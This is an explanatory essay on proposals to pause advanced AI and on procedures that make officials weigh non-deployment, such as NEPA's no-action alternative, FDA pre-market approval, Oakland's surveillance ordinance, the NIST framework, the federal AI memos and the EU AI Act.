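Max Hodak, co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, shared the stage with Hendrycks and objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". At present this looks exaggerated, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain, and governments can monitor chips without monitoring everybody. Carlsmith explains why it may become true. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and algorithms are much harder to monitor than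 chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. Inspectors would have to find clusters of 12,500 chips after three years and about 3,000 after five. A pause of one or two years could rely on counting chips, but a permanent ban would need either much wider inspection or a halt to research on algorithms.

Some Chinese critics see American calls to slow AI as a Cold War tactic. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered Amodei's first essay on pacing by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's plan combines cooperation with China on safety with continued controls on exports to it. To Beijing, agreeing to slow down while the United States restricts its access to chips could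 look like agreeing to stay behind. This objection is to the terms, and Chinese leaders have not rejected the aim. The same article quotes President Xi Jinping saying that AI should "always remain under human control". In the second version of the race game, each side would prefer that both held back, so the outcome depends on whether each believes the other will. Export controls may make China less able to race, but also less willing to believe that the United States would hold back.

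The broadest objection to a pause is that it would end progress, not just delay it. Supporters of a halt usually promise exceptions. Casar said his bill would leave many systems alone and looked forward to medical breakthroughs, and Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These exceptions would preserve less progress if the most valuable discoveries come from large general models, as Amodei expects. A halt can also last longer than the reasons for it. Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted nearly fifty years, and the European moratorium on new GM crops continued for almost six years without anyone voting for it. Sanders and Casar's pause would end when the new department issued its rules, so a department that lacked the staff, money or will to write them could extend it indefinitely.

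## Which procedures oblige decision-makers to consider not deploying?

Opponents of a technology get a hearing through a policy window only while it is open, but some laws and project rules make officials consider refusal every time, whether or not anyone is campaigning for it. Procedures differ in how they treat refusal. Refusal is a *required* finding if officials must refuse whenever a stated condition holds, such as too little evidence that a product works. It is a *permitted* finding if officials may refuse after a review but may also go ahead whatever they learn. It is *absent* if the procedure covers only how to go ahead.

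### The no-action alternative

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, US federal agencies must study environmental effects before they build, fund or license a project. An agency first checks whether the project belongs to a category it has already judged harmless, known as a categorical exclusion. If it doesn't, and the effects are small or unclear, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. If the agency expects significant effects, it writes a full environmental impact statement, which compares the proposal with alternatives, before deciding.

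The US National Environmental Policy Act originally required impact statements to discuss "alternatives to the proposed action", but did not say that these must include not going ahead. In 1978, regulations from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required every statement to include this no-action alternative. The Council's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) explained that the rule applied even if a court or Congress had ordered the agency to act, because no action provides a benchmark for measuring the other options. Agencies also had to include what others would predictably do if the agency did not act. If refusing a railway would lead someone to build a road and send trucks along it, the statement had to cover the trucks. Officials who believed that "it will happen anyway" therefore had to put that forecast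 in writing, where others could dispute it.

The same guidance gave "no action" two meanings. For a new project, it meant that the project would not take place. For a continuing programme, such as forest management, it meant carrying on as before. If a police force already uses facial recognition and proposes a policy for it, as Milwaukee's did, "no action" in the second sense would leave the software running. A procedure meant to keep refusal possible would have to list ending the software's use as a separate option.

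Congress added the no-action alternative to the text of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 2023. Section 4332 of title 42 of the U.S. Code now requires agencies to consider "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". For "a no action alternative", agencies must analyze any negative environmental impacts of not acting. The law firm Steptoe's *Congress Streamlines NEPA as Part of Debt Ceiling Package* notes that agencies had always considered no action, and that the new duty is to consider the harm of not going ahead.

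The wording is awkward because taking no action, such as leaving a forest alone, can hardly meet a need for a road. A lawyer could argue that the Act now requires an analysis of no action only when an agency chooses to include that option. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations would have settled the matter, but the council withdrew them after President Donald Trump revoked the order on which they rested. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect in April 2025, and the council made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

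Agencies now write their own NEPA procedures. The Council on Environmental Quality's non-binding *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* keeps the no-action alternative for full impact statements, but lets agencies use their "expert judgment" to decide which alternatives are feasible. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" in NEPA cases. An agency that discusses the no-action alternative only briefly therefore probably has a better chance in court than before.

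The requirement applies to few decisions. A 2014 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, cited an estimate that full impact statements make up less than 1% of NEPA analyses and categorical exclusions about 95%. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from the environmental group CATF, found that agencies had excluded 91% of energy-related federal actions from fuller review. Larger projects were more likely to get that review, as Congress intended.

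NEPA allows agencies to refuse a project but doesn't require them to. The Supreme Court has said the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Agencies do sometimes refuse. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management selected the no-action alternative for the Ambler Road, a 211-mile industrial road through northern Alaska (Rosen, Alaska Beacon). The bureau cited risks to wildlife, water and Native communities. In October 2025 Trump granted the developer's appeal and directed agencies to issue the permits promptly (White House, 2025). Lawsuits and the need for approval from Native landowners could still stop the road, according to KTOO's *Trump approves appeal for Ambler Road project, reversing Biden administration’s rejection* (2025).

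The Army Corps of Engineers had a stronger reason to refuse the Pebble Mine, a proposed copper and gold mine elsewhere in Alaska. NEPA required officials to describe Alaska without the mine, but the Clean Water Act sets conditions that a project has to meet. In 2020 the Corps found that the plan did not meet them, so it had to turn the mine down. Braun calls the denial rare in *Examining Why the Pebble Mine Died*.

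### Approval before sale

Drug law makes non-deployment the starting point. Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

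Congress then reversed the default. Since 1962 a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. The agency must refuse a drug that lacks adequate evidence of safety or "substantial evidence" that it works, even if the public hasn't asked it to. A company usually tests a drug in animals, then for safety in a few dozen people, then in hundreds of patients, and finally in larger trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Most drugs that reach human trials never go on sale.

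The default is different for trials. A company may begin testing in people 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency stops it, but it needs the agency's approval before it can sell. The approval rule in Sanders and Casar's bill would move advanced AI towards the rule for sales.

### Gates between phases

Companies developing new products often put a stage gate after each phase, where managers may stop the project, hold it or send the work back. Most respondents in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported nothing similar for AI.

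British research councils used a gate for SPICE, a project on whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon tethered one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water was harmless, but critics saw the test as a step towards geoengineering. In June 2011 an independent panel judged the plan against five criteria. The panel was satisfied with two of them, safety and compliance with regulations. It wanted more work on the other three, which covered how the team would explain the test, review the technology's possible uses and effects, and learn what the public thought.

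The research councils postponed the test that September, while campaigners including ETC Group called for its cancellation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application involving people connected with the project. Laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

The gate delayed a test that would have passed an ordinary safety review, and the case against the test grew stronger during the delay. The procedure allowed refusal. The panel never told the researchers to stop, but the person who ran the project decided against the test.

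### A vote before police buy

Some American cities apply the idea to police technology. Under the ordinance that Oakland adopted in 2018, the police must write a policy for using a proposed tool and a report on its effects. The report must cover alternatives, including methods that need no new technology. A citizens' privacy commission reviews the documents, and then the city council votes in public. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.

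A council that cannot make those findings must refuse, and if it does nothing, the police may not buy the tool. Under this rule, the invented council that had to choose between two kinds of deployment could also have chosen not to deploy. But the council judges the benefits itself, so a majority that wants a tool can usually make the findings needed to approve it. New York City's 2020 law is weaker. The police must publish their policies and take comments, but the council does not vote on each technology.

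### The same device in AI rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Once an organisation has mapped a system's context and likely effects, it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. At the managing stage, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". It also considers workable alternatives that don't use AI.

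This comes close to a no-action alternative, and it covers development as well as deployment. The framework allows organisations that follow it to decide against a system, but it is voluntary, and the organisation that wants the system makes that decision.

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued a binding memo on AI that affects people's rights or safety. It required agencies to adopt minimum safeguards, including an impact assessment and testing in realistic conditions. From December 2024, agencies had to stop using any such system that lacked the safeguards, unless they had an extension or a waiver. The memo also barred agencies from using a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

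The Trump administration replaced the 2024 memo in April 2025 with one on accelerating federal use of AI. The new memo gave agencies a year to put similar safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, and they must still stop using systems that do not comply. They must also still complete an impact assessment, but it leads to an official signing to accept the risk. Both memos require non-deployment when safeguards are missing, though an agency's own chief AI officer may grant waivers. The 2024 memo dealt more directly with systems that have every safeguard in place but do too little good to be worth having.

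The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives suppliers and users separate duties. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, the supplier must show that it meets the Act's requirements and judge the remaining risks acceptable. If the system fails, the supplier must decide not to sell it. For most high-risk uses, though, the supplier carries out the check itself.

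Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They describe how and how often they will use it, who is affected, what harm those people may suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. They then notify a regulator. The assessment doesn't require them to compare using the system with not using it, although an authority could still decide against the system after reading it.

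Some EU laws other than the AI Act require decision-makers to consider not going ahead. The 2014 environmental directive requires an outline of how the environment would probably develop without the project, according to *Desired but Neglected* (Jiricka-Pürrer, Bösch and Pröbstl-Haider, 2018). EU data protection law requires organisations to assess whether risky processing of personal data is necessary, and regulators can forbid the processing. A welfare office buying software to rank benefit claims might therefore have to justify using the data, but its AI Act assessment could omit whether it needed the software.

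| Procedure | Refusal is… | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA impact statement | Permitted | The federal agency |
| US drug approval | Required if evidence is inadequate | The FDA |
| SPICE stage gate | Permitted | Research councils and the project team |
| Oakland's ordinance | Required unless the council makes set findings | The elected council |
| NIST framework | Permitted | The organisation, voluntarily |
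| 2024 federal memo | Required if safeguards are missing, advised if benefits are too small | The agency |
| 2025 federal memo | Required if safeguards are missing | The agency |
| AI Act, check before sale | Required if the system fails | Usually the supplier |
| AI Act, rights assessment | Absent | The body using the system |

The AI Act's outright prohibitions are missing from the table because they settle the matter in advance.

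### Systems that cannot work

Drug law allows regulators to refuse a product that does not do what its maker claims, a ground for refusal that most AI rules treat lightly. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, applies it to "Impossible AI", meaning systems for tasks that no AI could ever perform, such as detecting emotion or personality, predicting crime, or inferring gender or sexuality. Better data cannot fix a system if what it claims to measure cannot be measured. Critics of emotion recognition, for instance, point to research showing that people do not express the same feeling in the same way.

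This argument is narrower than a moral objection and in some ways stronger, because even a council that likes surveillance has no reason to pay for a tool that doesn't work. Sharma provisionally accepts the common examples, without arguing that each is impossible or that governments should ban them all.

Sharma identifies three barriers in the United States to acting on the argument that a technology cannot work. First, Congress rarely passes technology laws, even when the public supports them. Second, impossibility is hard to prove, because researchers and companies tend to treat failures as problems they will eventually solve, and people's opinions on predictive policing follow their opinions on the police. Third, "criti-hype" is criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do. Senator Jeff Merkley, for example, worried that emotion recognition could help governments accurately pick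 out dissidents in a crowd. That fear might lead to a ban on the software at protests, but it would leave employers free to use it in hiring and would support its makers' claims that it works.

Requiring approval before sale would largely remove the problem of proof, because nobody has to show that a drug could never work to keep it off the market. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as evidence. Suppose human raters label photographs of faces "angry" or "calm", and software agrees with them 95% of the time. The vendor can report 95% accuracy, although nobody asked the people in the photographs how they felt. A regulator would have to reject that test, and so take a side in the scientific dispute.

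Sharma's argument that NIST's guidance ignores whether systems work is too harsh on the 2023 framework, which includes checking whether a system achieves its purposes. However, the framework names no task as impossible. Sharma also suggests using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, but notes that it had not yet acted against false claims about what an AI product could do. Soon afterward, in November 2024, the FTC announced a settlement with Evolv, which had sold AI weapons scanners to schools. Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. It could keep selling the scanners because the FTC's case concerned the advertising.

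### The token paragraph

Officials can satisfy a requirement to consider refusal with a few sentences that nobody takes seriously. Jiricka-Pürrer and colleagues tested for this in Austria, where the option of refusal is called the zero alternative. They examined the environmental statements for 100 projects, including roads, ski runs, quarries and wind farms.

About 10% of the statements ignored the zero alternative. Almost 30% misused it, mostly by describing present conditions without comparing them with the project, and some cited economic interests to show that the project was necessary. About 20% did the minimum, and only 36% went beyond it. More than half of the assessments of broader plans, such as regional zoning, went beyond the minimum, possibly because they come before anyone has designed a particular project. But close to 40% of them gave no usable account of other alternatives.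 The researchers graded documents and did not trace decisions, so they cannot say how often a good analysis changed the outcome.

*Alternatives in Project EIA*, from the International Association for Impact Assessment, advises that no action should be part of the analysis but not "unduly emphasized" if it is unrealistic. This saves time when doing nothing is clearly unworkable, as with a bridge that is about to collapse. But it also lets the people who want a project decide that refusing it is unrealistic, as they do when they claim the project is inevitable.

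A token paragraph is still worth something, because opponents can quote a weak reason in court or at the next election.

### The victims of delay

Refusing products by default harms people who would have benefited from them during the wait. In the 1970s the American pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 lives a year in the United States. Later trials confirmed that beta blockers, the class of drugs that includes practolol, prevent deaths after heart attacks, so some Americans probably died because of the delay. But practolol itself damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, so the same caution also protected Americans from a dangerous drug.

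Suppose, hypothetically, that a useful product saves 100 lives a year, and a harmful one kills 100 a year for three years before anyone withdraws it. If a review takes two years and catches every harmful product, delaying a useful product loses 200 lives, and stopping a harmful one saves 300. The review therefore saves lives overall if more than 40% of products are harmful. That threshold is lower if the review is faster or the harm is harder to reverse. Nobody knows what share of advanced AI systems are harmful, but it would differ greatly between spelling checkers and systems that could help make a biological weapon. This is a reason to require approval for some systems and not others.

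The FDA has relaxed its default against approval but kept it. After protests by people with AIDS, it began in 1992 to approve some drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, provided that companies confirmed the benefit later. NEPA's 2023 amendment addresses the same objection, that refusal can also do harm, by requiring an agency that considers refusing a solar farm to count the environmental harm of not building it. An AI assessment could similarly estimate how many people would wait longer for a benefit decision without the software.

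### Who writes the review?

Project sponsors can also gain control over the reviews meant to check them. The 2023 amendments let a sponsor draft the environmental documents, although the agency must evaluate them and remains responsible for their contents. Martin and Perls (2025), in *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures*, found that the council's first draft template dropped an earlier instruction to ensure that sponsors' documents had scientific integrity and used reliable data. The Act still requires both. The template also made publishing a draft impact statement optional, so the public might not see the sponsor's account of the no-action alternative until the agency had finished reviewing it.

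When the FDA reviewed Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, the law required it to refuse approval without substantial evidence that the drug worked, but officials decided what counted as substantial evidence. In November 2020, ten of the agency's 11 outside advisers voted that the main trial did not show the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June under the accelerated route. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen, which gave up the drug in 2024.

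Opponents of a project can also use a review for their own purposes. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) summarises a comment from one supporter of withdrawing the NEPA regulations, who complained that opponents of development had used the Act to stifle important infrastructure. A long enough delay can end a project that would have passed review, without anyone having to give a reason for refusing it.

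Outside reviewers reduce the risk of capture but do not remove it. The FDA, for example, overruled its outside advisers on Aduhelm, but their votes were public, so anyone could see that it had done so. When an AI supplier checks its own system, or an agency's own officer grants a waiver, there may be no public vote to compare with the decision.
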